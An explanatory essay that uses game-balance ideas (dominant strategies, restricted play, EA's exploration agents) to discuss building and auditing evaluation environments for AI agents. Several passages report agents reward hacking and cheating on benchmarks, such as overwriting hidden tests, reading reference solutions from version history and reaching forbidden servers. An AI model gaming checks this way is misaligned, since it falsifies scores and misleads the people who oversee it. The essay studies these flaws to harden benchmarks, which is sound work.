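# Using game balance and playtesting methods to build evaluation environments for AI agents

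## Game balance, playtesting and AI evaluation environments: the basic ideas

Game balance means tuning a game's rules and numbers so that several strategies remain worth playing and the outcome depends on skill. Playtesting means having people or programs play a game, before or after release, to find out how it behaves. Studios need both because nobody can tell from the rules alone which strategy will be strongest. People who build tests for AI agents (systems in which a language model takes actions with software tools over many steps) have a similar problem, because they learn which behaviour their scoring rewards only after they have written the task and the scoring method.

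The fighting game *Super Street Fighter II Turbo* has a secret character, Akuma, whom players select by entering a long code. Akuma can throw fireballs from the air, which nothing else in the game can counter. Most characters can never beat him, according to *What Should Be Banned?* by the game designer David Sirlin. Sirlin's *Playing to Win Overview* rates Akuma's matches against every other character at 9-1 or 10-0, meaning he is expected to win nine or ten of every ten games between experts. American tournament players saw at once that every match would become Akuma against Akuma, so they banned him.

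The AI counterpart is τ-bench, a benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring method) that tests agents on customer service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these and leave the booking database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35%.

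### Dominant strategies and exploits

Sirlin calls a multiplayer game balanced if a reasonably large number of the options open to a player are viable, especially in play between experts. A game is deep if it stays strategically interesting after experts have practised it for years or even centuries. Balance in this sense requires both viable options and fairness. Options are viable if they give players meaningful choices during play, with enough context to choose among them strategically. A game is fair if players of equal skill have a roughly equal chance of winning, even if they start with different characters, armies or decks. The number of options alone is a poor measure of balance, because a game can offer thousands of moves that all lose to one other move and only make the game harder to learn.

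That one other move is dominant, which Sirlin's *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 2* defines as strictly better than anything else the player could do. The table below illustrates this with CaST, a simple two-player game that Leigh, Schonfeld and Louis built around three strategies in *Using Coevolution to Understand and Validate Game Balance in Continuous Games*. A crate runner fetches a crate from the middle of the board and carries it home for points. A territory grabber drives over as many tiles as possible, since holding more tiles than the opponent also earns points. A thief waits for the opponent to pick up the crate and then takes it. By design, running beats grabbing, grabbing beats stealing, and stealing beats running. The table adds a fourth strategy, an overpowered ship. That strategy and all the numbers are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the expected wins in ten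 games for the player in the row.

| | Crate runner | Territory grabber | Thief | Overpowered ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate runner | 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Territory grabber | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Thief | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Overpowered ship | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Without the last row and column, the game has no best strategy. Whatever one player favours, the other has a reply that wins eight games in ten, and a player who picks among the three at random expects to win five in ten against any of them. The overpowered ship has the highest number in every column, so adding it back makes it the best choice whatever the opponent does. Two players who want to win will both choose it, and each will win half the games.

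The win rates in that last cell are perfectly equal, but three of the four strategies are not worth playing, so equal win rates alone don't show that a game is balanced. Rupp (2025) notes in *Combining Procedural Content Generation and Heuristic Simulations for Automated Game Balancing* that writers on games share no single definition of balance, but many take equal win rates as the sign of it. Rupp also requires that no single strategy dominate.

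A degenerate strategy is a way of winning that makes most of the intended play pointless, whether or not it breaks a rule. An exploit is a specific sequence of actions that gains a win or a score through a flaw in the game or test. Many exploits are not degenerate. For example, *Street Fighter Alpha 2* has a bug that lets a player land the game's strongest attack on a standing opponent who should have time to block it. Tournament players adopted the trick, learned to interrupt it, and kept playing the game, which Sirlin still considers excellent.

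It survived because opponents had every reason to look for a counter. Most agent benchmarks have no opponent. They are closer to Sirlin's imaginary version of the strategy game StarCraft, in which nobody may attack. Players build bases for five minutes, and a formula scores them. Such a game may offer many decisions and several routes to a high score, but players can't counter each other's strategies, so an exploit keeps its full value until a designer removes it.

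Players also shape a game through what they choose to play. The metagame is the pattern of strategies a population uses, and how those strategies fare against one another. Old Sagat, another character in *Super Street Fighter II Turbo*, easily beats about half the cast. Top Japanese players tacitly agree not to use him, but American players have no such agreement. Sirlin reports that the characters Old Sagat beats so easily flourish in Japan and rarely appear in America, although the rules are identical. A designer with data from only one country would misjudge which characters are weak.

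### Who tests a game, and what they find

A studio's internal testers know what the designer intended, and the experts among them can spot a problem long before match results show it. Sirlin's *Game Balance and Yomi* calculates that testing a card game with 20 characters would take 3,800 games to play each of the 190 pairings twenty times, and the data would still be poor. If a pairing is even, twenty games have only an 18% chance of ending ten to ten, and a 12% chance of giving one side fourteen wins or more. Two experts who work out, halfway through their games, how one character prevents the other from winning can report it the same day, even though their earlier results make the pairing look close. But experts also overreact to changes and claim that no counter exists when one does, and the best strategy found during a test period may only be the best that anyone has tried so far.

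Outside players can test a game in greater numbers and for longer than a studio can. The case against Old Sagat rests on ten years of tournaments, which no studio could stage before release. Outside players can also judge whether a game feels fair, which can't be determined from a win rate. Rupp had people play the original versions of game levels and versions rebalanced by a program, and they found the rebalanced version fairer in most scenarios.

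Telemetry is the automatic recording of play. Blizzard, the studio behind StarCraft, uses its online service to record how long games last, which tactics succeed and which maps people choose. Such records are better for measuring how common something is than for explaining why it happens. They are also misleading when they cover too few matches. When fans of the card game BattleCON used match results to chart the win rate for each pairing, most came out as 100% or 0%.

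Programs can play far more games than people can. A scripted bot follows fixed rules, which makes it useful for repetitive tests. In Rupp's work, bots play a level many times and a program counts how often each side wins, so it can check a change to the level without a human playtester. The bots will miss any style of play that their author did not program.

Learning agents search for strategies themselves. Leigh and colleagues set two populations of simulated players against each other. In each generation, the players in one population face a sample from the other, and the successful ones pass on their settings. In a balanced game, both populations should keep moving round the cycle as each counters the other. If one strategy dominates, one population should settle on it while the other keeps changing in search of a counter. As Leigh and colleagues acknowledge, the agents could only mix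 the three built-in behaviours in different proportions and adjust how they steered, so the method would have missed a winning strategy outside that mix.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation has five parts. The task states what the agent should achieve. The environment is the simulated or sandboxed setting where the agent acts, including the tools, files and rules. The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the agent has completed the task, and the score is the total of the verifier's decisions. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the verifier a "grader" and distinguishes the agent's harness from the software that runs the whole test.

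One of the guide's example tasks is to fix a login routine that accepts an empty password. Suppose an evaluator runs it like SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in public Python projects. The environment is a copy of the project from before the fix. The model gets the bug report, tools and a limit on how much text it can use. The harness then repeatedly carries out the action the model requests and returns the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple loop like this, with a prompt that also includes an instruction not to modify the tests. In the login task, the model reads the code, adds a check for empty input, and stops.

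The verifier then applies the model's change to the project and runs two groups of tests, which Epoch AI lists as part of every SWE-bench sample. The first group failed because of the bug and should now pass. Here it would include a test that the program rejects an empty password. The second group passed before the change and should still pass, for instance a test that an ordinary login works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model is not shown these tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

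The score is the share of tasks passed, but agents vary from one attempt to the next, so the score can depend on how attempts are counted. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries, and a 42% chance of three successes in a row. The first figure is useful when one success is enough, and the second when the agent must succeed every time.

### Reward hacking and construct validity

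Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent worked. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. An agent that replaced every test with the assertion that one equals one would score 100% without completing any job. Researchers have since automated the search for such vulnerabilities with an agent called BenchJack. Agents can also gain an unfair advantage without tampering, as Anthropic saw in internal tests when Claude read the version history left over from earlier attempts at the same task.

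An agent doesn't need a clever strategy to get an undeserved score. The τ-bench agent that returns empty responses is a null agent, meaning one that does nothing or acts at random. Evaluators run null agents to check that an agent can't pass a task without ability.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it claims to measure. Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a rigorous agent benchmark. Task validity requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the verifier reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task. If either condition fails, the score can overstate or understate the agent's ability. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven failed task validity and seven failed outcome validity.

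Evaluation scores can be badly wrong without any cheating, and some errors understate an agent's ability. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher at the company then found, among other faults, a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

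### Three kinds of failure

Some failures come from a flaw in the rules of the simulated world, which lets agents do something the real situation would not allow or exposes the answer to them. CVE-Bench asks agents to attack vulnerable websites, and one of its goals was to make a website contact a forbidden server. Agents could reach that server directly because it was on the same network. When Zhu and colleagues blocked this route, success rates fell by 10%. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where a program could read them.

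Other failures come from the verifier rather than the world. Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the duration of a route when the correct answer was 63 minutes. CVE-Bench's verifier checked the database log for a command that delays a query, and counted the attack as successful even if the command had never run. This inflated performance by 32.5%. Verifiers can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes tests so specific that they could reject correct repairs.

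The remaining kind is a task whose difficulty is a poor measure of ability. The forbidden requests in τ-bench are realistic, and the right result is an unchanged database. But an agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so a pass does not show that the agent read the ticket rules correctly. Zhu and colleagues also blame the verifier for checking something so simple. A task can also be too hard to be informative. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, showed that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular folder. An agent might fail only because it guessed the wrong folder. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts, the most likely cause is a faulty task.

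Real cases can fit more than one of these categories. In SWE-Lancer, the environment let the agent reach the tests, and the verifier then relied on whatever was there. The distinction is still useful because each kind of flaw needs a different repair. Hardening is a change that stops an exploit from earning a score, such as closing a network route or rewriting a log check. It cannot make a task informative if an agent can pass by saying nothing. For that, an evaluator could pair each forbidden ticket change with a permitted one and give credit only for handling both correctly, so that the null agent would earn no credit. This pairing is a proposal, though it follows Anthropic's advice to test both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it should not.

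### What a studio wants and what an evaluator wants

Studios balance games for their players. Jaffe (2013), in *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, describes balancing as the phase in which designers adjust a working game to be deep, fair and interesting. Even balance sometimes gives way to the player's experience. Sirlin, for example, resists changes that would leave a huge man made of rock with fewer hit points than a young ninja. An evaluator instead wants an accurate score, and a test can provide one whether it is tedious or absorbing.

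Methods borrowed from one field therefore need to be checked before they are used in the other. A game designer may want two characters to be evenly matched (5-5) when experts play them, but adjusting a benchmark until strong and weak agents score alike would make it useless for telling them apart. Designers may also have reason to leave an exploit in a game. Sirlin warns developers that players enjoy using "unfair" tactics, and that removing one can be a mistake if it isn't strong enough to win tournaments by itself. Evaluators have no such reason for leniency, since even a modest exploit adds points that an agent didn't earn through ability.

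The hardest cases to judge are unplanned strategies that may be perfectly good. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen. The verifier marked the attempt as a failure. A game studio could keep such a trick if players liked it. The evaluator has to decide whether the task was meant to test following the expected procedure or serving the customer, since the failing grade is correct only in the first case.

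## Restricted play: measuring what a game rewards by forbidding something

After deciding what a game should reward, a designer still has to find out what it does reward. Jaffe argues that counting what players do in a large set of recorded games can mislead. In chess, players move their knights far more often than their kings, but nobody would conclude that the freedom to move the king hardly matters. A game may also have several equally good strategies, and the recorded players may happen to prefer one of them. This is a bigger problem with programs, which can be heavily biased towards one style of play.

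Win rates from ordinary play can mislead in the same way. Suppose that players who jump a lot tend to lose. Jumping may be harmful, or players who are already losing may jump out of panic. If winners jump more, jumping may be a habit the best players share but that other good strategies don't need. A player's choice of character is better evidence because it comes before the match, but it can still depend on the player's skill. In *PlayStation All-Stars Battle Royale*, a fighting game Jaffe worked on, weak players picked one character in 14% of their games and skilled players in fewer than 0.5%, so that character's raw win rate partly reflects who was playing it.

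*Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play* (Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, 2012) proposes forbidding a player one action or habit and recording how often it wins against an unrestricted opponent. The restricted player otherwise plays as well as it can. The further its win rate falls below about half, the more winning depends on the forbidden action or habit.

### From a balance question to a win rate

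Jaffe defines the measure for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let A be a player, R a restriction, and A_R the same player obeying R. The value of whatever R forbids is then read from

P(A_R beats A) + ½ P(tie).

When both sides start on equal terms, a result of 50% means that the restriction does not hurt the restricted player. The definition assumes that A knows about R and exploits it, which makes the test deliberately harsh. For example, a fighter who may never attack low faces an opponent who has stopped guarding against low attacks.

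Designers usually reserve the word "fairness" for starting positions, as when they ask whether White has too large an advantage in chess. Jaffe's idea is that many other balance questions become questions about fairness once one of the players has a handicap:

| Designer's question | Restriction on the player |
|---|---|
| How much does an action matter? | May use it at most k times, or must use it the first k times it is available |
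| Does long-term planning matter? | Looks at most k moves ahead |
| Does unpredictability matter? | Chooses at random among at most k options |
| Does a player have to react to the opponent? | Sees only its own actions for the first k rounds |
| Does it pay to keep several routes to victory open? | Treats some kinds of win as losses |
| Is the winner clear long before the end? | Gets a small bonus for reaching positions within k moves of the end |
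| Are the starting positions fair? | Always starts from a given one |

A designer can vary the severity of the restriction by changing k. In the planning test, a player with k = 0 moves at random, and a player with k = 1 is greedy, picking the move whose immediate result looks best. If the greedy player does almost as well as one that looks ten moves ahead, the game rewards quick tactics more than strategy.

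### Monsters Divided

Jaffe's group built a tool to run these tests and used it on Monsters Divided, a card game their lab was developing to teach fractions to schoolchildren. Each player has three monster cards, each with a colour and a fraction, and two power cards that add to a fraction or multiply it. Both players can see all the cards. In each round, they put down a monster at the same time, and the two colours determine how to compare the fractions. Blue overrides red, red overrides green, and green overrides blue. The lowest fraction wins a blue round, the highest wins a red round, and the one closest to one half wins a green round. Players may then apply a power card to either monster. The winner takes a trophy in the colour of the winning monster, and after a tie both players take one. To win the game, a player needs one trophy of each colour or three of the same colour.

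The three monsters were Red 1/1, Green 1/2 and Blue 1/6. Without power cards, Blue beats Red, Red beats Green and Green beats Blue. In one of the tool's analyses, a player forbidden to play Red 1/1 wins 11.54% of games. Judging by the rules, the win rate is probably this low for two reasons. The player can never earn a red trophy, so they can win only by collecting three trophies of one colour. The opponent, knowing that Red will never appear, can also keep playing Green, which beats Blue and ties with Green unless a power card changes the result.

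The designers then used such figures to choose the power cards, at first testing one card at a time. With a card that adds 1/2, a player without Green won 13.54% of games, compared with 7.83% for a player without Red and 7.44% for one without Blue. Green was the easiest monster to give up, so it was too weak. The new card could raise Green only to 1/1, which ties with Red. A card that adds 2 brought all three figures to about 10.8%.

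Other cards caused different problems. When the power card multiplied a fraction by 2/3, a player who never used it on their own monster still won 47.41% of games, so that use of the card was nearly worthless. A player moving at random won 11.99%, which was more than the designers wanted. They then paired this card with one that multiplies by 4, but this made the game too hard for simple strategies, and the greedy player won only 3.41%. Finally, they tried a pair in which one card multiplies by 2/3 and the other adds 1/2. The greedy player won 7.95% with this pair, and the designers judged it ready for human playtesters.

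The team went through about twenty versions this way, and Jaffe estimates that the tool saved up to twenty rounds of manual evaluation. This estimate comes from the tool's builders, who had no comparison group of designers working without it. The designers also relied on intuition to decide which figures were acceptable. Restricted play can show that random moves win 12% of games, but designers still have to decide whether that is too many for a game aimed at ten-year-olds.

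### One agent instead of two players

Most agent benchmarks have no opponent, so the original definition does not apply to them directly. Gulyaev (2023) avoids this problem in *Game-theoretic analysis of the Restricted Play principle* by comparing a restricted and an unrestricted version of the same player. Under one of the thesis's criteria, a game discourages an unwanted kind of play if the best strategy that includes it has a payoff below u* − ε, where u* is the best payoff the player can achieve and ε is a small margin. The payoff can be the worst case over everything opponents might do, or an average. The average suits a benchmark better because a benchmark's score is already an average over tasks and attempts.

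An airline benchmark might be designed to discourage agents from answering customers without consulting the ticket rules. It meets the criterion if the best agent that never consults the rules scores clearly below the best agent that is allowed to.

No agent benchmark appears to have gone through a full set of such tests. An evaluator could remove the instructions, a tool, the agent's memory of earlier steps or its opportunity to plan, help the agent adapt to the loss, and run the same tasks again. The score should fall if the benchmark is supposed to require what was removed, but not if what was removed is a suspected shortcut. Zhu and colleagues in effect ran such a test on a shortcut when they cut off the direct route to the forbidden server in CVE-Bench. Success rates fell, which showed that agents had been relying on that route.

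The next table uses invented numbers for an agent that normally passes 70% of a set of airline tasks meant to test whether it can apply ticket rules.

| What the evaluator takes away | New score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket rules | 68% | The tasks hardly test the rules, or the agent can find or guess them |
| The customer's request | 40% | Many tasks give away the goal elsewhere, or accept the same result whatever the goal |
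| The booking lookup tool | 10% | This agent needs the tool, as intended, though another agent might manage without it |
| The agent's record of its own reasoning | 76% | The agent uses the record badly, so the fault is in the agent or harness |
| Files left over from earlier attempts | 45% | Many passes depended on leaked information |
| Every action | 30% | The verifier rewards doing nothing on almost a third of the tasks |

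An unchanged score under a restriction is stronger evidence than a lower one. If an agent passes without being given the ticket rules, the tasks can be passed without that information, and no further experiment will change that. If it fails, the evaluator has learned only that this agent could not pass without it. A higher score under a restriction means that the unrestricted agent was not playing as well as it could, since it could have chosen to behave like the restricted one.

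### What researchers have taken away so far

In 2026 several groups ran experiments that resemble parts of this, mostly for other purposes. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) came close. The researchers needed command-line tasks that an agent could not solve without a clue hidden in its environment. They took 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and kept cutting necessary details from the instructions, while preserving the goal, until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve them. They excluded six tasks that it could still solve. They chose a strong model because weaker ones will very likely fail where it fails. The six tasks would be a problem for anyone testing whether agents follow written requirements, but they need not be faulty, since working out a missing detail from the surrounding files is a real skill.

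In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took moments from recorded episodes in three simulated environments, removed the goal by replacing the task description with "xxxx", and told five models that they could ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld (a set of household tasks), 94.6% in WebShop (a simulated online store), and 36.7% in ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, it acted 99.7% of the time when what it could see suggested a next step, such as when it had picked up an object and walked to a shelf, but 28.9% of the time when the choice was open.

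These rates measure how often the agents acted, not how often they succeeded. They don't show that an agent can pass the benchmarks without knowing the goal, but they give an evaluator a reason to check. A restricted-play version would let the agents continue to the end of each episode and then apply the normal verifier.

Deleting instructions also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect a model. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) controls for this by replacing instructions with meaningless symbols and checking that the full prompt has exactly the same number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Any remaining difference in the score then can't come from length.

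Agents can also replace what an evaluator takes away. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tested agents without descriptions of the databases or hints about errors in the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by only 0.05, to 0.43, but it made 7.6 more tool calls per attempt, for an average of 37.9. Agents without the descriptions examined the databases to find out how they were organised. The small drop is therefore a poor measure of how much knowing the database's structure helps. To measure that, an evaluator would have to withhold the descriptions and block the searches that replace them. Jaffe mentions such combined restrictions but does not develop them.

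A restriction can also remove an agent's chance to act and observe the result. The zero-shot baseline in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gets a single view of the scene, writes one thought and takes one action, without tools or a second try. It is meant to give a lower bound on how much of each level is solvable without interaction. The researchers gave it its own prompt instead of reusing the one for multi-step agents. That is good practice for any restriction, because an agent following advice about tools it no longer has will play worse than it needs to.

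Removing memory has produced a rise like the one in the table. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning raised its average reward on 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718. Nearly all the gain came from security and web tasks, and the result for coding tasks barely changed. It is more likely that old reasoning was hindering this agent on some tasks than that the tasks don't require memory, as an evaluator who saw only the average might conclude.

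Planning is harder to forbid, because a language model has no setting for how many moves it looks ahead. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out experiments, varies the tasks instead. Its optimization tasks also require the agent to decide what to try, how often, and when to stop. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 30.0% of these tasks, compared with 41.4% of all 35 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 10.0%, compared with 35.7%. The lower scores may reflect weak planning, but the optimization tasks could be harder for other reasons. Restricted play avoids that ambiguity by keeping the task the same and changing only the player.

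The most drastic experiment removed the language model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service and clean them up. Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model got 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself, which left the models almost nothing to decide. The verifier was also flawed because it checked the form of a submission and never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records earned 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy report earned 0.648.

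Zhang and colleagues then returned those decisions to the model and scored the records against the truth. Eight models that had looked the same now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Both changes were needed to remove the reward for invented data and make the score depend on the model. Even with an accurate verifier, every model got the same score while the harness made the decisions, and the old verifier produced wrong scores once the models made them.

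The audit also contains a small example of why observation is not enough. In one version of the benchmark, the model's only decision when a request failed was whether to retry or skip it. The model never skipped in 120 episodes, so the records could not show how skipping compared with retrying, and more episodes of the same kind would not have helped. Zhang and colleagues recommend first running simple fixed policies, such as one that always retries and one that always skips, which is effectively restricted play.

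### The agent that does nothing

Evaluators already use one extreme restriction, the null agent, which does nothing. It costs little to run and needs no language model. The best-known result is from τ-bench, where the null agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. It also passes 6% of the retail tasks. In a November 2025 talk, Kang said that the null agent outperforms o4-mini-high, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. WebArena has a similar weakness, because its language-model judge accepts an empty reply when the right answer to a task is "N/A".

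Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that makes no choices and prints the entire database. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, this agent passes because the verifier only checks whether the reply contains certain text from the database. A null agent would not reveal this flaw, so it makes sense to run several trivial agents that fail in different ways.

These findings come from work on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of 43 checks that Zhu and colleagues compiled for people who build or use agent benchmarks. One check is whether the benchmark's makers report results for trivial agents. At least seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed lacked such results: SWE-Lancer, BIRD, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench, MLE-bench and WebArena. The makers may have run trivial agents privately, but readers had no such baseline to compare the scores with.

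An evaluator can't correct a score just by subtracting that floor. Doing so on τ-bench would give the GPT-4o agent −3%, even though it may have completed bookings that a null agent never could. An agent that tries to help can also fail the forbidden requests that the null agent passes, so reporting results for forbidden and permitted requests separately is more informative. *AgentAbstain* (2026) goes further and pairs them, much as the previous section proposed for ticket changes. Each of its 263 pairs has one task on which the agent should act and one on which it should hold back. The instructions for the two kinds average 308 and 310 characters, so an agent can learn little from their length about whether to act.

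An idle player can also be the wrong baseline. *AutoPILOT* (2026) tests agents on real-time games and includes two trivial players. One never acts, wins no tasks and makes average progress of 0.027, while the other sends random valid moves, wins 5.8% of tasks and makes average progress of 0.258. An agent with a progress score of 0.25 would look quite capable compared with the idle player, even though it did no better than the random one.

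### How good the restricted player has to be

Monsters Divided is so small that the tool could calculate the best possible play under each restriction. Jaffe points out that this would not work for most interesting games, and that a restriction may hurt a perfect player much more or much less than it hurts a real one. In a game like chess, perfect play always leads to the same result, so there is no win rate to measure.

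For larger games, Jaffe suggests Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many continuations. It needs no advance knowledge of good strategy, and a designer can forbid certain moves or make it stronger by allowing more playouts. Jaffe also planned to adjust its strength to match a particular human player, but the dissertation only describes a design for this. A designer might want to know how well someone could do with only a few of a game's moves, but in a large game, any algorithm would probably be too slow to find the best few.

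Evaluators of AI agents can't calculate perfect play. A model that learned to work with a search tool may do badly without it, while another model, or the same one with better advice, does well. The score under a restriction is therefore a lower bound on what is possible without the forbidden thing. An evaluator can raise that bound by telling the agent about the restriction, trying several strong models and keeping the best result. Testing this thoroughly is expensive, especially with many restrictions.

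The results also go out of date. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) checked successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, for cheating. Agents often cheated by finding the reference solution in a project's version history. On tasks that all the compared models had passed, the researchers confirmed cheating on 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Fable 5. A test that used Opus 4.7 as its strong player could easily have made the benchmark look safer than it was. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1, although the setups and sets of tasks differed between models. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those.

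Luo and colleagues also found that blocking the route an agent had used to reach a solution could leave the same information available by another route. So if an evaluator running a restricted-play test forbids one command for reading the version history and the score stays the same, the agent may not have needed the history, or it may have read it some other way. The evaluator has to check the record of the agent's actions to tell which.

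## Electronic Arts: learning agents that search game maps for exploits

Restricted play can only test for faults that somebody already suspects. Researchers at Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the *Battlefield* series of shooting games, have worked on finding faults that nobody has thought of. They train programs to move around game maps and then look at where the programs got to.

### Why scripted bots were not enough

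The studio's problem was the amount of testing. In *Towards Advanced Automated Game Testing with AI*, Gisslén and Tollmar quote a colleague's estimate that one hour of play on every map and in every mode of *Battlefield V* takes 2,304 hours of testing, which would occupy 288 people if done daily. Matches hold up to 64 players, which probably explains much of the total. In *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) estimate that testing the whole game's 601 features by hand would take about half a million hours, or roughly 300 work-years.

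EA already had scripted bots called AutoPlayers. GDC Vault's *AI for Testing*, the summary of a conference talk, lists uses for them ranging from full 64-player endurance tests to specific test cases. A tester gives a bot an objective such as moving, defending or attacking, and lower-level code works out the details. The bots typically follow a navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces that the developers compute in advance. This is efficient, but the mesh rarely covers the unexpected places where players often get stuck.

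### Rewarding agents for reaching a goal

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020) replaced the mesh with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to favour those that earn a reward.

At each step, their agent receives a list of numbers instead of the screen image: its position relative to the goal, its distance from the goal, its speed and direction, whether it is climbing or touching the ground, and the state of two timers, one for its next jump and one for the end of the attempt. It detects its surroundings through twelve rays cast in different directions. It can walk, turn, step sideways and jump, like a player with a controller. It receives a small reward whenever it moves towards the goal and an equal penalty whenever it moves away. It receives no specific reward for finding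 bugs or exploits.

The researchers built small maps with known faults. In one, a wall had no collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid, so a character could walk through it. They ran a scripted bot and the learning agents on this map and drew heat maps of where each had been. The scripted bot followed its navigation mesh and never went through the wall. The learning agents discovered that they could, and once fully trained, they took a nearly optimal route through it to the goals.

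Another map had five areas that trapped any character who entered them. This time the researchers marked where each attempt ended. Attempts that ran out of time clustered in these areas, and all five traps were obvious in the picture.

Testers also need records from the whole of training, because agents cover different parts of a map at different stages. On the map with the missing wall, the agents had spread fairly evenly over the ground after 5 million training steps, but by the end they kept to the efficient path. A tester who watched only the finished agents would have seen the exploit they used most and little else. On a map with moving platforms, one goal lay beyond two thin ledges, and the agents reached it only at the end of training, so a tester who looked only at earlier records would not have seen them reach it.

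Bergdahl and colleagues calculate that their agents performed 30,000 actions a second, about as many as 3,000 human players. This compares only the number of actions, though, and people notice many things these agents can't, such as a missing texture or an unfair fight. Training took between 50 million and 1 billion frames, depending on the map.

These results demonstrate the method more than they measure its performance. The researchers planted the faults themselves, and their scripted bot could not have found the missing wall because it never left the mesh. On a map that small, a bot moving at random might also have found the missing wall.

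### Rewarding agents for reaching somewhere new

*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) included a random explorer in its comparison and used a much harder map. The map measures 500 metres by 500 and has lifts, climbable walls and places that a character can reach only by a series of jumps. The paper also removed the goal and rewarded agents only for going where few agents had been before.

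To compute the reward, the program needs to know when a place counts as new. It keeps a list of visited points. If an agent is more than 5 metres from every point on the list, its position becomes a new point with a visit count of 1. Otherwise the program adds 1 to the count of the nearest point. If N is that count, the reward is

0.5 × (1 − N / 500).

A new point therefore gives a reward of almost 0.5. The reward falls to 0.25 by the 250th visit and to zero by the 500th. All the agents share one list, so one agent's visits to a point also reduce the reward the others get there. The researchers settled on the 5-metre threshold by trial, because a smaller one makes the list very long and a larger one makes rewards so rare that the agents struggle to learn.

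Each attempt lasts one minute of play. At first the agents start near the middle of the map, but later they start from points already on the list, favoring those with few visits. An agent can therefore start at the edge of the explored area and use its minute to go further.

With 320 agents running in parallel, this method covered about 90% of the map in around 24 hours. The researchers estimated full coverage at 25,000 points and averaged the results over five runs. The random explorer used the same rule for choosing starting points but reached only the easily accessible areas, so the learning agents' advantage came from what they had learned about jumping and climbing. The learning agents did better still with a camera view in addition to the rays.

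Coverage alone doesn't show designers what is wrong. The game engine displays the visited points as red cubes on the map, and somebody has to notice cubes where there should be none, or gaps where there should be cubes. Gordillo and colleagues give designers several ways to narrow the search.

One way to find exploits is to draw a boundary around the playable area before training. When an agent crosses it, the program saves the agent's path if the crossing point differs clearly from earlier ones. The saved paths revealed a wall segment whose collision shape the researchers had deliberately removed. They also revealed a fault the researchers had not planted, where agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine flung them into the sky and out of the map. Designers can also draw such a boundary around an area inside the map. The researchers did this for two areas that should have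 been unreachable, and the agents got into one.

Another display shows where attempts ended. Outliers on it revealed every trap the researchers had planted, as well as an unplanned gap between two platforms that characters could fall into but not escape.

The most interesting find came from a graph of the agents' movements between points on the map. A designer picks two points, and the program draws a route from one to the other. Players were supposed to take a lift to one high platform, but the program's route went straight up the wall at a corner where the slope was a little too gentle. The count of visited points could not have exposed this fault, because players were allowed on the platform and only the route was wrong. After the researchers changed the slope, the program's route used the lift.

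### What happened in production

Both studies used maps that did not change while the agents learned. Gillberg and colleagues then put learning agents into two games under development, *Battlefield 2042* and the 2023 horror game *Dead Space*, and describe this as possible but difficult.

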